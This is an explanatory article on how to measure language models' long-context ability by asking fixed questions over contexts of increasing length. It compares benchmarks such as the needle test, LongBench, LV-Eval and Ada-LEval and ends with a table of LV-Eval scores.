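# Measuring long-context ability by asking the same questions over contexts of increasing length

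## Why is it hard to compare a model's scores on short and long texts?

People use language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to answer questions about contracts, reports, novels and computer code. Long-context ability is a model's capacity to do this well when the text is long. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers. The questions about long texts are usually different from the questions about short texts, so the scores can differ for reasons unrelated to length. One remedy is to ask the same questions several times, each time with more text around the passage that contains the answer.

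A model reads text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The Decoder, an AI news site, equates 128,000 tokens with about 100,000 words. The context is all the text that a model receives along with a question, and the context window is the largest number of tokens that the model can take in at once. According to *Ada-LEval* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT had a window of 2,000 tokens at its launch in November 2022, and about a year later GPT-4 Turbo had one of 128,000 and Claude 2.1 had one of 200,000. The database company Chroma notes that windows of millions of tokens are now common.

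A large context window guarantees only that the model accepts a long text. Suppose someone asks about a 300-page report, and the answer is in one paragraph on page 212. That paragraph is the evidence, the part of the context needed to answer the question. A model that answers correctly from that paragraph alone may not do so when given the whole report. To find out, a tester can surround the evidence with filler, which is any text added to make the context longer.

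### The needle in a haystack

The best-known test of this kind dates from 2023, when Greg Kamradt hid a single sentence (the "needle") in a long document (the "haystack") and asked GPT-4 Turbo to retrieve it. The document consisted of Paul Graham's essays, and the hidden sentence was that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a rerun based on Kamradt's code. The steps are to join the essays to the desired length, insert the sentence at a chosen depth, ask "What is the most fun thing to do in San Francisco?", and mark the reply.

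Kamradt's slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, report results for 15 context lengths between 1,000 and 128,000 tokens, with the sentence placed at 15 depths from the top of the document to the bottom. GPT-4 Turbo's recall started to slip in the longer contexts when the sentence was between 10% and 50% of the way down. Kamradt then ran the test on Claude 2.1, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that the model's large window takes careful prompting. Willison (2023) noted that one extra line raised Claude 2.1's score on Anthropic's version of the test from 27% to 98%, with contexts of the same length. The line started the model's reply by introducing the most relevant sentence. So even in this simple set-up, a low score on a long text did not show that the model had no access to the sentence.

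Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues (2024) observe in *BABILong* that newer models often score perfectly on the test. They consider it useful as a basic check but too weak to tell strong models apart. They also object that its original version used the same needle at every position and length, and had another language model score the answers from 1 to 10. Chroma describes the task as simple lexical retrieval, meaning that the model can succeed by matching words in the question to words in the text.

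The needle test is crude, but unlike many of the more ambitious benchmarks, it uses the same question, answer and evidence at 1,000 tokens and at 128,000. A drop in score therefore can't be due to a harder question.

### When every question has its own document

A benchmark can also ask questions about real documents instead of planted sentences. The leading collection of this kind in 2023 was *LongBench* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023), which has 4,750 test items from 21 datasets in English and Chinese. They cover questions on one or several documents, summaries, code completion and a few artificial tasks. The English items average 6,711 words, which was long for models of the time. Each item has a context of only one length, and that length varies with the type of task. Contexts average 1,235 words in a dataset that asks for the next line of a computer program, 10,614 in one that asks about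 meeting transcripts, and 18,409 in one that asks about stories and film scripts. A model that does worse on the longest items than on the shortest is therefore also doing worse on stories than on code. *Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) criticizes earlier benchmarks because length and task changed together, so a drop in score could come from either.

Bai and colleagues built a variant, LongBench-E, to reduce this problem. They took 13 of the English datasets and aimed, in each, for similar numbers of items with contexts of up to 4,000 words, 4,000 to 8,000 words, and more than 8,000 words. They intended the slope of a model's scores across the three ranges to indicate its long-context ability. For GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, the strongest model in the comparison, the average over all the datasets fell from 51.5 to 47.4 to 42.4, which looks like an effect of length alone.

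Scores on individual datasets are much less regular. On MultiFieldQA-en, a set of questions about single documents from several fields, the same model scored 57.4 in the shortest range, 43.0 in the middle one and 61.8 in the longest. This is probably because the three groups contain different questions, and few of them (67, 70 and 13). A few easy questions can raise the average of a group of 13 substantially. It is less likely that the model reads 6,000 words badly and 10,000 words better than 3,000.

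In other datasets, length changes the task itself. In TREC, the model sorts questions into types, using a context of 100 to 600 worked examples, so a longer context gives more help. GPT-3.5's accuracy there rose with length, from 57.7% to 71.7% to 75.3%. In PassageCount, the model counts the distinct passages in a shuffled set that contains repeats. A longer context generally holds more passages to compare, and accuracy fell from 9.8% to 1.1%. LongBench-E's overall average combines cases where length helps, cases where length is the difficulty, and cases where the questions happen to differ.

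*LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024), a successor, has much longer and harder material but the same structure. Its 97 annotators uploaded documents they had read or used and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. The benchmark has 503 questions with four options each, on contexts of 8,000 to 2 million words. Human experts also answered the questions, with search tools and a 15-minute limit. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in three ranges of length, with the models answering directly.

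| | Under 32,000 words (180 questions) | 32,000–128,000 words (215 questions) | Over 128,000 words (108 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 53.3 | 52.4 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 44.4 | 34.0 | 41.7 |
| o1-preview | 62.6 | 53.5 | 58.1 |
| Human experts | 47.2 | 59.1 | 53.7 |

Newer models have replaced these three, but the pattern comes from the questions as much as from the models. Two of the models do better on the longest documents than on the middle ones, and the human experts do worst on the shortest. Bai and colleagues attribute the lack of a steady decline to the mix of tasks, which differs a good deal between the length ranges. The experts correctly answered 22% of the questions on sets of academic papers, where the median context is 27,000 words, and 75% of the questions on translating a language from a vocabulary book, where the median is 132,000 words. Chance also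 affects the results, since a score of around 40% on 108 questions has a standard error of nearly five percentage points.

The process for selecting questions may have further skewed the comparison. If a reviewer answered a question correctly within three minutes, it went back to its writer as too easy. A reviewer can search a larger share of a short document in that time, so the questions that survived on short documents may be harder. Reviewers returned only 7% of submissions for this reason, so the effect could be small. Three language models also screened the questions, and a question failed if all three answered it correctly. When a document exceeded their context windows, the models saw it with the middle cut out, so an easy question about the missing part could have passed. Bai and colleagues do not measure either effect, and it is impossible to work them out from the scores alone.

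They advise comparing different models within one range of length, not one model across ranges. This is sound because all the models face the same questions within a range. But the comparison doesn't show how much a single model's score drops as the text grows, which is what a user of that model would most like to know.

Researchers still report LongBench v2 scores by length. In *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026) trained models on short contexts with a method meant to make them better at long ones. One of these models, Olmo3-7B-Instruct, improved from 28.2% to 32.4% on contexts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, and from 19.4% to 41.8% on contexts of 64,000 to 128,000. The gains within each range are informative. But the trained model scored 9.4 points higher on the longer range than on the shorter one, while the untrained model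 scored 8.8 points lower. Because the two ranges contain different questions, neither difference measures the effect of length on the model.

### What an average over mixed lengths reflects

A related problem arises when a benchmark reports one score for items of many lengths, because the most common lengths can dominate the average. *100-LongBench* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested five methods for extending the length that a model can handle on the original LongBench, and split the scores on individual datasets by length. Within the same dataset, scores varied considerably between length ranges, and the average was close to the score in whichever range had the most items. In Multi-News, where the task is to summarise several news articles on one event, most items have under 4,000 words of context. Each method's average was close to its score on those items, so the Multi-News average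 mostly reflects performance on short contexts.

A model's average score depends on the mix of short and long items in the dataset. If a model gets 60% on short items and 20% on long ones, it averages 56% on a dataset with 90 short items and 10 long ones, and 24% on a dataset with 10 short items and 90 long ones. Yang and colleagues report that this effect is large in a benchmark that researchers were using to rank long-context methods.

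Yang and colleagues point to two further problems with giving each item a single length. First, the average score does not show the length at which a model begins to fail. Second, some methods compress contexts to a fixed number of tokens and leave shorter ones unchanged, so their score on a dataset of mixed lengths combines compressed and uncompressed results in unknown proportions. Yang and colleagues responded with a benchmark whose contexts can be set to any length, and with LongScore, which measures how far a model's score moves from its level on short contexts.

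### Keeping the question and changing the length

By then several groups had already built benchmarks that kept the questions the same at every length, as the needle test does, but made them harder. Two of these appeared in February 2024. *LV-Eval* (Yuan, Ning and colleagues, 2024) uses the same questions at five lengths from 16,000 to 256,000 words. It was also meant to fix contexts that were too short for the new windows, questions that a model could answer from memory, and unreliable automatic marking. To isolate the effect of length, Levy and colleagues padded the same true-or-false questions in their dataset, FLenQA, to sizes between about 250 and 3,000 tokens.

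Ada-LEval followed in April. Wang and colleagues objected to test sets with items of all lengths "entangled together". In one of their two tasks, the model picks the best answer to a programming question from a growing set of candidates, and the questions are identical at every length from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. In June, Kuratov and colleagues published BABILong as a harder alternative to the needle test. They scattered simple facts, such as who went to which room, through the text of old books and asked questions that often require combining several facts.

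For example, a tester might ask a model, "Who repaired the town hall clock in Varnby in 1911?" The evidence is a 150-token paragraph on the history of this invented town, and it names a watchmaker, Marta Lind. The tester prepares five contexts. The first is the paragraph alone, and the other four contain the same paragraph, word for word, inside 2,000, 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of unrelated text. The model gets the question once with each context, and the correct answer is always "Marta Lind."

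Suppose the model answers correctly up to 32,000 tokens but names someone else at 128,000. A single error could be chance, so the tester repeats this with several hundred question-answer pairs and calculates the share of correct answers at each of the five sizes, or length levels. These shares, plotted against length, form the model's length curve, and the share for the paragraphs alone is its base score. If the curve falls from 90% to 60%, harder questions can't explain the 30-point drop, because the questions are the same at every length.

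## What does keeping the questions fixed isolate?

In the Varnby test, each question serves as its own control. Medical researchers similarly measure the same patients before and after a treatment, so that differences between patients can't be mistaken for an effect of the treatment. Here the questions correspond to the patients and the added text to the treatment. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, calls this a repeated-measures design, and Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, calls it a within-subject design.

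To define what the test measures, write Y(i, L, c, p) for the model's score on question i when the context is L tokens long, the filler comes from source c, and the evidence is at position p (say, halfway through). If the tester marks a single answer, Y is 1 or 0. If the model answers the same question many times, Y is the share of correct answers. This is a better estimate, because a model can answer correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. The length effect is the average change in score over the same questions when only the length changes:

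length effect = average over all questions i of [Y(i, long, c, p) − Y(i, short, c, p)]

A negative value means that the model does worse on the long contexts. If the short context contains only the evidence, it has no filler, so c and p matter only for the long one. A tester with several fillers can average each question's results over them before subtracting, as *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) did with ten fillers.

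### Five questions at three lengths

Suppose the tester has five questions about Varnby and asks each one at three context lengths. In the table, 1 is a correct answer and 0 is a wrong one.

| Question | Evidence alone | 8,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who repaired the clock? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Who built the bridge? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| When did the school open? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| What did the mill produce? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
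| Who owned the ferry? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 80% | 60% | 40% |

The length effect is −20 percentage points at 8,000 tokens and −40 at 128,000. The average falls by the equivalent of one question at each step, but three answers change each time. At 8,000 tokens, the model gets the school and mill questions wrong and the ferry question right. At 128,000, it gets the clock and ferry questions wrong and the mill question right again. Only the school and clock answers follow the average, going from right to wrong and staying wrong.

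Real models can also keep the same average accuracy while their accuracy on individual questions changes. Zhang and colleagues put 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of standard exam questions, which need no evidence from the context. GPT-4.1's average accuracy on one exam, MMLU-Pro, stayed at 78%. But on the 10% of questions with the largest drops, its accuracy fell by an average of 19.7 points, after correcting for changes expected from chance alone. Gains on other questions made up for these losses. Which questions are affected also depends on the length of the filler. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens of filler had almost no correlation (0.08) with those caused by 10,000.

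Some answers change and then change back. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) reports on a system that searches a collection of documents before it answers, tested as the collection grew in three steps. The answers to 59 of 400 questions changed after at least one step, and repeated runs confirmed the changes. Twelve answers changed at two steps in a row, and six of those ended up the same as they started.

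Now suppose that another tester uses one set of questions with short contexts and a different set with long contexts, and the model scores 80% on both. Length seems to cost nothing. But the questions in the short set might have scored only 60% in long contexts, and those in the long set might have scored 100% on their evidence alone. Length then costs 20 points in both sets, and the tester misses it because the long set happens to be 20 points easier. In general:

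observed difference = length effect on the long set + (base score of the long set − base score of the short set)

In this case, 0 = −20 + 20. The tester never asked the long set's questions on short contexts, so they can't separate the two terms. When both sets contain the same questions, the term in brackets is zero.

### What cancels and what does not

Subtracting a question's short-context score from its long-context score removes anything that shifts both scores by the same amount. Suppose a hard question scores 40% in a short context and 30% in a long one, while an easy question scores 90% and 80%. Each contributes −10 points, so the difference in difficulty doesn't affect the result. The same is true of awkward wording, background knowledge the model lacks, and a strict marking rule, as long as each lowers both scores equally.

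Longer contexts don't lower scores equally on all questions. In *Context Rot*, a Chroma report, Hong, Troynikov and Huber hid sentences that varied in how close they were in meaning to the question. The better models did well on all of them in short contexts, but as the context grew, scores fell faster for the less similar sentences. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, found a related pattern in 6,550 questions on documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They measured the spread of the evidence as the share of the other text that lay between the first and last pieces of evidence. Scores fell sharply with length when the evidence was widely spread, and stayed fairly stable when it was in one place.

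Keeping the questions fixed cancels out their difficulty only if difficulty lowers scores by the same amount at every length. If longer contexts lower scores more on some questions than on others, the measured effect of length depends on which questions the tester chose. A 20-point drop on questions about single paragraphs applies only to the model and questions tested, and the drop could be much larger on questions that require comparing two chapters.

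The marking rule creates a similar problem. In FLenQA, the true-or-false dataset, models more often gave neither answer as the contexts grew, and Levy and colleagues counted those replies as wrong. Part of the measured drop is therefore a failure to follow the instructions, whether or not the model also failed to find the answer. Questions that the model can answer from memory, by contrast, make the average effect look smaller because they score the same at every length.

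### What changes when a context grows

Increasing the length L can change several things at once. The model has more text to process. If the filler goes between the evidence and the question, they are further apart. If some of the filler resembles the evidence or the topic of the question, the model has more passages to rule out. Such filler is called a distractor, while neutral filler is unrelated to the question and unlike the evidence. For the clock question, a paragraph about a clockmaker in another town would be a distractor, and a recipe would be neutral filler.

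A test that simply adds text measures the combined effect. To separate the parts, researchers have to choose where the text goes and what it replaces:

| Arrangement | Text to process | Distance from evidence to question | Competing passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral filler between evidence and question | Grows | Grows | None |
| Neutral filler before the evidence | Grows | Constant | None |
| Masked filler between evidence and question | Constant | Grows | None |
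| More documents in the same total length | Constant | Roughly constant | Grow in number |

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses the first three arrangements. Masking makes the model's calculations skip the filler, so the model works only from the evidence and the question, which are still far apart. The scores of two small open models fell in all three cases. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) uses only the second arrangement, with all the filler placed before an evidence passage of up to 256 tokens. This keeps the distance between the evidence and the question constant, but the evidence is always in the last part of the context, so the results may not apply to evidence elsewhere.

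Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025; a different Levy) used the fourth arrangement in *More Documents, Same Length*. They started with questions that each came with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs, two to four of which held the evidence. They then removed some of the other paragraphs and lengthened the remaining ones with text from the same Wikipedia pages, keeping the total length constant and the evidence in about the same position. Most of the models scored 5% to 10% higher with fewer documents, but the Qwen2 models were unaffected.

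An experiment can also keep the number of passages constant and change only how strongly the others compete with the one containing the answer. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, gave a small model, Phi-2, one passage with the answer and 19 that a search engine had ranked as highly relevant. It answered 24.5% of the questions exactly. When they replaced 15 of the 19 with less relevant passages of the same length, it answered 30.5%. With only the answer passage, it answered 52.5%. Competition therefore explains part of the loss, and the remaining 22 points combine the effect of the extra text with that of the four highly relevant passages left in.

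### The conditions for a clean comparison

Levy and colleagues set requirements for FLenQA's data so that a falling score would reflect the longer context. The evidence must be necessary and sufficient to answer the question and stay the same at every length. The filler must not contradict the evidence or interfere with reasoning about it, and the tester must be able to control where the evidence goes. They also checked that the models could answer most of the questions from the evidence alone, and they wanted each paragraph to read naturally.

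In one example, a paragraph states that Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton, and another states that Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker. The question is whether Samantha Arnold is younger than Julian Barton. The model needs both paragraphs, and it can't know the answer in advance because a program drew the names at random.

If a question can be answered without the evidence, a model can miss the evidence in a long context and still answer correctly, so accuracy stays flat as the context grows. Levy and colleagues cite earlier research in which models answered questions that supposedly required several pieces of evidence, even though the models had seen only some of the pieces.

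If the evidence isn't sufficient, the base score is too low, and longer contexts may help by supplying what was missing. Xia warns that passages marked as evidence can omit neighbouring sentences or alternative names that the full text contains. The base score can also vary with the size of the excerpt. In the study by Repantis and colleagues, another small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered 51.5% of the questions exactly when the evidence was a 50-word excerpt centred on the answer, but only 31.0% in a run with 80-word excerpts. Comparing the same long-context score with each of these would give length effects that differ by about 20 points.

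If shortening a context also removes facts needed to answer the question, the results can wrongly suggest that shorter contexts hurt the model. Arjmandi cut BABILong contexts to a quarter of their length in two ways. Cutting from the middle without regard to content lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1, while cutting only filler raised it by 0.104. The first method left the necessary facts intact in fewer than 1% of cases, so it mostly measured the effect of missing facts.

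Filler that contradicts the evidence changes the question. If another paragraph in the Varnby context says that a man named Olsen repaired the clock in 1911, the question has two possible answers, and a model that replies "Olsen" may not have overlooked Marta Lind. Levy and colleagues avoided this by leaving out any filler paragraph that mentioned a person or thing from the evidence.

If the evidence is at the start of the short contexts and in the middle of the long ones, a drop in performance could come from either the position or the length. FLenQA has versions with the evidence at the beginning, in the middle, at the end, and in two random places, so a tester can compare lengths with the position held constant.

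Finally, a low base score leaves little room to fall. On true-or-false questions, guessing gives 50%, so a model that scores 55% on the evidence alone can lose only about five points before it is guessing. It would look robust to length even though it could hardly do the task. The five models that Levy and colleagues tested had more room to fall, since four scored above 89% on the evidence alone and the weakest, GPT-3.5, scored 77%. But when Zhang and colleagues added filler to Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard exam, GPT-4.1's accuracy barely changed from a base of only 3.8%.

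### Three strengths of control

Benchmarks that report scores at several lengths differ in how much they hold constant.

The strongest control keeps the question, answer and evidence the same at every length. The needle test, FLenQA and LV-Eval all do this. Yuan and colleagues built LV-Eval from 1,729 question-answer pairs. If the conditions above hold, a drop in score must come from the added text.

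In other tests the question stays the same but a longer context contains more evidence. In Oolong, for example, the model has to find something like the most common label in a list of items. Every item counts towards the answer, so a longer list means more counting as well as more reading. The answer can also change, so when Arjmandi shortened the lists, the correct answer had to be recomputed from the remaining items. The counting may matter more than the reading. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), models processed many separate items in one request. Padding the items from an average of 136 tokens to 326 made little difference to the success rate when the number of items stayed the same.

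Some tasks of this kind can be turned into tests with fixed evidence. In GraphWalks, the model gets a list of links between points in a network and has to trace which points it can reach from a given start. Hong and colleagues object that a longer context means a larger network and so a harder task, but many of the links are irrelevant because the model can't reach them within the number of steps allowed. Arjmandi removed only such links and confirmed that the correct answer stayed the same in all 550 tasks. On the 50 tasks given to the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.700 with the full list and 0.705 with a quarter of it. Oolong can't be converted this way because it has no filler to remove.

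The weakest control keeps only the type of task the same and uses different questions at each length, as LongBench-E does. *CL-bench* (2026), which tests how well models learn new material from the context, groups its results by context length in this way. All the models did worse on longer contexts. *CL-bench* attributes this to the greater difficulty of learning from more material and possibly also to the models' limited ability to reason over long contexts, but the scores can't separate the two causes.

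Statistical adjustment can partly make up for weak control. Qin and colleagues estimated how the score varies with context length while accounting for the model, the source of the question, the amount and spread of the evidence, and the number of reasoning steps that depend on one another. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of context length within a task was associated with a score about 1.7 points lower. The same move in the number of reasoning steps was associated with a score about 1.6 points lower. They describe these figures as associations, not causal effects. This kind of adjustment covers only properties that someone has measured, whereas asking the same question at every length also holds unmeasured ones constant.

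## How are the contexts of different lengths built?

To ask one question at five lengths, a tester needs five texts that all contain the evidence. How the tester chooses and arranges the extra text affects what else changes as the context grows. LV-Eval is a good example to study because Yuan and colleagues describe its construction in detail and published a revised account in October 2025.

The benchmark has 11 datasets, six in English and five in Chinese. Each of its 1,729 question-answer pairs has five contexts, of 16,000, 32,000, 64,000, 128,000 and 256,000 words, for a total of 8,645. In the Chinese datasets, these lengths are in characters instead of words.

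### From one question to five contexts

Yuan and colleagues took nearly all the pairs from existing question sets and removed unsuitable ones. They drew 200 questions at random from DuReader, a Chinese set, and dropped 24 whose reference answers were longer than 360 words. They also removed questions from MultiFieldQA that could be answered with common sense alone.

Each question comes with one or more supporting documents that contain the evidence. For each length level, Yuan and colleagues add documents from unused questions in the same source dataset, one at a time, until the total reaches that level. They then shuffle all the documents together and put a label such as "Passage 12" in front of each. They call the added documents "distracting", but most act as neutral filler because they have nothing to do with the question.

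Filler from the same source as the evidence sometimes contains a distractor by accident, and a longer context can include more of them. For example, one item asks when the director of the film *Nallavan Vazhvan* died. In its 16,000-word context, passage 30 names the director and passage 15 gives the director's biography. Llama-3-8B took its answer from passage 27, which is about a different director.

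In six of the datasets, Yuan and colleagues also add distractors. They gave GPT-4 each question and its answer and asked for two statements similar to the original fact. Some drafts contradicted the truth, such as one that called Albert Einstein an Italian astronomer, which an annotator corrected by changing the name to Albert Beverley. The corrected statements go into the context at random points between sentences. Two linguistics students took three days to check 557 instances, one for each distinct question in the six datasets. The procedure does not add more distractors to longer contexts. If a question has two at every length, they are 16 times as sparse at 256,000 words as at 16,000.

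The last step is to replace keywords, so that a model can't answer from memory. In the Varnby example, an annotator might change "Marta Lind" to "Greta Holm" in the answer and everywhere in the context. Yuan and colleagues did this in six datasets, with 1,924 replacement rules in total. Outside the two needle tests described below, they used between three and four rules per question. They told annotators to prefer words without synonyms, because catching every synonym of a replaced word is hard. The risk of missing one should grow with the context, since a longer text has more places where the old wording could remain.

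Two of the 11 datasets are instead needle tests, each with a single question and filler from books. At each level, Yuan and colleagues create 200 contexts by inserting the fact the question asks about at 200 evenly spaced positions. The total of 1,729 pairs includes each of these two questions 200 times, so LV-Eval has 1,331 distinct questions.

### Words or tokens

A context's length in tokens, unlike its length in words, depends on the model, because model families use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. In Ada-LEval, Wang and colleagues measure every context with GPT-4's tokenizer, so a context of 16,000 tokens may be somewhat longer or shorter for another model.

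Measuring context length in words has a drawback, because context windows are measured in tokens. At The Decoder's ratio of 128,000 tokens to 100,000 words, LV-Eval's five levels come to about 20,000, 41,000, 82,000, 164,000 and 328,000 tokens in English. A whole English context at LV-Eval's "128k" level therefore doesn't fit in a 128,000-token window.

The two units are easy to mix up. Yuan and colleagues estimate that a model with a window of 32,000 tokens sees all of a context at the 32k level and half of one at the 64k level. This may be about right for the Chinese dataset they apply it to, but for English text the shares would be closer to 78% and 39%. *Dynamic Chunking and Selection for Reading Comprehension of Ultra-Long Context* (Sheng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes the LV-Eval sets as ranging from 16k to 256k tokens, which understates the length of the English ones by about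 a fifth.

The levels are also approximate. LV-Eval's contexts range from 11,896 to 387,406 words, although its levels run from 16,000 to 256,000. The procedure adds whole documents until the total reaches the level, so a long final document can take a context far past it. That could explain the longest contexts, but not those that fall short of their level. Ada-LEval is more exact. In its main task, contexts at the 16,000-token level average 15,646 tokens, and none exceeds 15,964.

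### How far apart the levels are

LV-Eval doubles the length at each step, which is a common choice. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) also doubles the length, but for models that read images as well as text. It tests them with questions about long documents at five lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and by default reports results for only the two longest.

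Doubling covers a wide range with few levels, but it locates a drop only to within a factor of two. The main task in Ada-LEval has extra levels at 6,000 and 12,000 tokens. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 17.0% at 8,000 tokens and 2.5% at both 12,000 and 16,000. Without the 12,000 level, a tester could not have known that the drop came in the first half of that interval. Unusual levels make comparison harder, though. *LEAPS* (2026), which tests how well models learn patterns and keep track of changing information, includes a level at 96,000 tokens, but its comparison with other benchmarks had to leave that level out because many of them have no contexts of that length.

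Long levels are also expensive to run. The average context in LV-Eval is 102,380 words, so a model reads about 885 million words or characters in a full run, just over half of them at the 256k level. Yuan and colleagues ran one commercial model, Moonshot-v1, only at the two shortest levels because of the cost. Wang and colleagues used 50 questions per level from 32,000 tokens up, so each answer changes the score by two percentage points.

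The lowest level also matters. LV-Eval starts at 16,000 words and has no level with the evidence alone, so it provides no base score. It can measure how much a model's score drops between 16,000 and 256,000 words, but not how much it has already dropped by 16,000. Ada-LEval starts at 1,000 tokens and 100-LongBench at 2,000.

### Extending the same filler or sampling it afresh

A tester can nest the contexts, so that each longer one contains all the text of the shorter one plus more, or draw new filler for each length.

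Suppose the pool of filler for the clock question includes a page about Nils Berg, who repaired the school clock in a neighbouring town in 1911. If the contexts are nested and the page is in the 8,000-token context, it is also in all the longer ones, so a model it misleads at 8,000 tokens gets it again at 32,000. With fresh filler at each length, the page could be in the 8,000-token context but not the 32,000-token one, and the model could go from a wrong answer to a right one as the context grows.

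Fresh sampling does not bias the average over many questions, because the filler at each level is a random draw from the same pool, as it is with nesting. However, it makes the results for individual questions more erratic, since the text changes along with its length. Nesting avoids this, but one page that happens to make a question harder can then affect its results at every level. A tester can reduce this problem by building several nested sets with different filler for each question, though this multiplies the number of model runs.

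Neither method keeps the number of accidental distractors constant. Suppose the pool has 1,000 documents of 800 words each, and one of them is misleading. A context of 16,000 words contains about 20 documents, so it has a 2% chance of including the misleading one. A context of 256,000 words contains about 320, so it has a 32% chance.

Yuan and colleagues describe sampling separately for each length level, which suggests that they drew fresh filler each time, although they don't state whether the longer contexts contain the shorter ones. Their shuffling also puts the evidence in a different place at each level. The positions should roughly balance out over a dataset, but some datasets have as few as 99 questions. The two needle tests avoid this problem because they place the fact at the same 200 relative depths at every level.

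### Keeping the evidence together or scattering it

Some questions need two or more supporting documents. In hotpotwikiqa-mixup and dureader-mixup, Yuan and colleagues scatter these documents among the filler. In the other datasets, they keep the supporting material in one block. For example, some questions in loogle-MR-mixup and loogle-CR-mixup need several facts from one long document, which they keep whole.

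The difference matters more as contexts grow. Two points placed at random in a text are on average a third of its length apart, so two scattered documents are about 5,300 words apart in a 16,000-word context and about 85,000 words apart in a 256,000-word one. In a document that stays whole, the distance between the facts is the same at every context length. A longer context in hotpotwikiqa-mixup therefore has both more filler and more widely spread evidence, which Qin and colleagues found to go with steeper losses.

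LV-Eval's scores aren't enough to determine how much scattering lowers performance. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, two models from 2024 with windows of 128,000 tokens, can fit the full contexts up to the 64k level. From 16k to 64k, Llama's score barely moved on hotpotwikiqa-mixup (27.5 to 27.6) and fell slightly on loogle-MR-mixup (23.6 to 21.6). Qwen lost about 15% of its score on hotpotwikiqa-mixup and about 14% on loogle-MR-mixup. The two datasets contain different questions, and only hotpotwikiqa-mixup has confusing facts and replaced keywords. A cleaner test would build both arrangements for the same questions.

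### Two other ways to assemble a context

In 100-LongBench, Yang and colleagues start with one randomly chosen article that a task is about, such as a report with a question on it. They add articles from datasets of the same general kind until the total is just under the target length, then shuffle the articles. They use related material because they consider the needle test, whose filler is unrelated to the hidden fact, unrealistic. In practice, people and search systems often give a model several similar documents at once. The instructions can also name the passage that the question is about, so the model doesn't have to find it.

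Yang and colleagues generated 100 samples for each task and length, but they don't describe reusing the same questions at every length. If the questions differ, the control is weaker than in LV-Eval. For a 2,000-token context, they also recommend articles of under 1,000 tokens, so that at least two fit. The article with the answer may therefore tend to be shorter in shorter contexts, and a model would then have less text to search even if it knew which article to read.

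Ada-LEval's main task, BestAnswer, lengthens the context by adding more answers to choose from. The questions come from the programming website Stack Overflow, and the correct choice is the answer that the person asking accepted. Wang and colleagues first add other answers to the same question that people posted before the accepted one. For longer contexts, they add answers to similar questions, defined as those that share at least 40% of their topic tags. At 16,000 tokens there are about 100 wrong answers.

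Each piece of filler in this task adds another option to choose from, so random guessing would score 26.7% at 1,000 tokens and 1.1% at 16,000, a fall of more than 25 points. GPT-4-Turbo scored 73.5% and 44.5% at those lengths, well above chance at both, but some of its 29-point drop may come from the larger number of options rather than from difficulty reading longer contexts.

The construction changes above 16,000 tokens. At 32,000, Wang and colleagues ran short of similar questions, so they accepted any that shared a single tag. They also built only 200 items for each level above 16,000, compared with 7,526 for each shorter level. GPT-4-Turbo scored 30.0% at 32,000 tokens, 14.5 points lower than at 16,000, but the questions and the kind of filler also differ between the two levels.

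The other task, TSort, has almost no filler. The model has to put four shuffled segments of a book in order, and the segments get longer at each level. The chance of guessing the order is always 1 in 24, or 4.2%. However, the questions change with length, because the segments are the material to sort and they come from different stretches of text at each level.

### LV-Eval's results, then and since

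Yuan and colleagues tested ten models in the original 2024 version. The table gives each model's average score over the 11 datasets on a scale from 0 to 100, rounded from the figures in *LVEval*, a documentation page for Loom-Scope, a toolkit that runs existing benchmarks. The windows are in tokens and the levels in words or characters.

| Model | Window | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k | 256k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
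| ChatGLM3-6B-32k | 32k | 30.7 | 26.6 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 7.2 |
| BlueLM-7B-32k-Chat | 32k | 24.1 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4-8k | 8k | 18.3 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-3.5-16k | 16k | 14.1 | 8.2 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Yi-6B-200k | 200k | 13.7 | 12.0 | 9.8 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| Llama2-7B-32k-Instruct | 32k | 13.7 | 10.1 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| LongChat-7B-32k-v1.5 | 32k | 13.5 | 10.7 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
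| Qwen-7B-8k-Chat | 8k | 7.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Vicuna-7B-16k-v1.5 | 16k | 5.8 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 4k | 4.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

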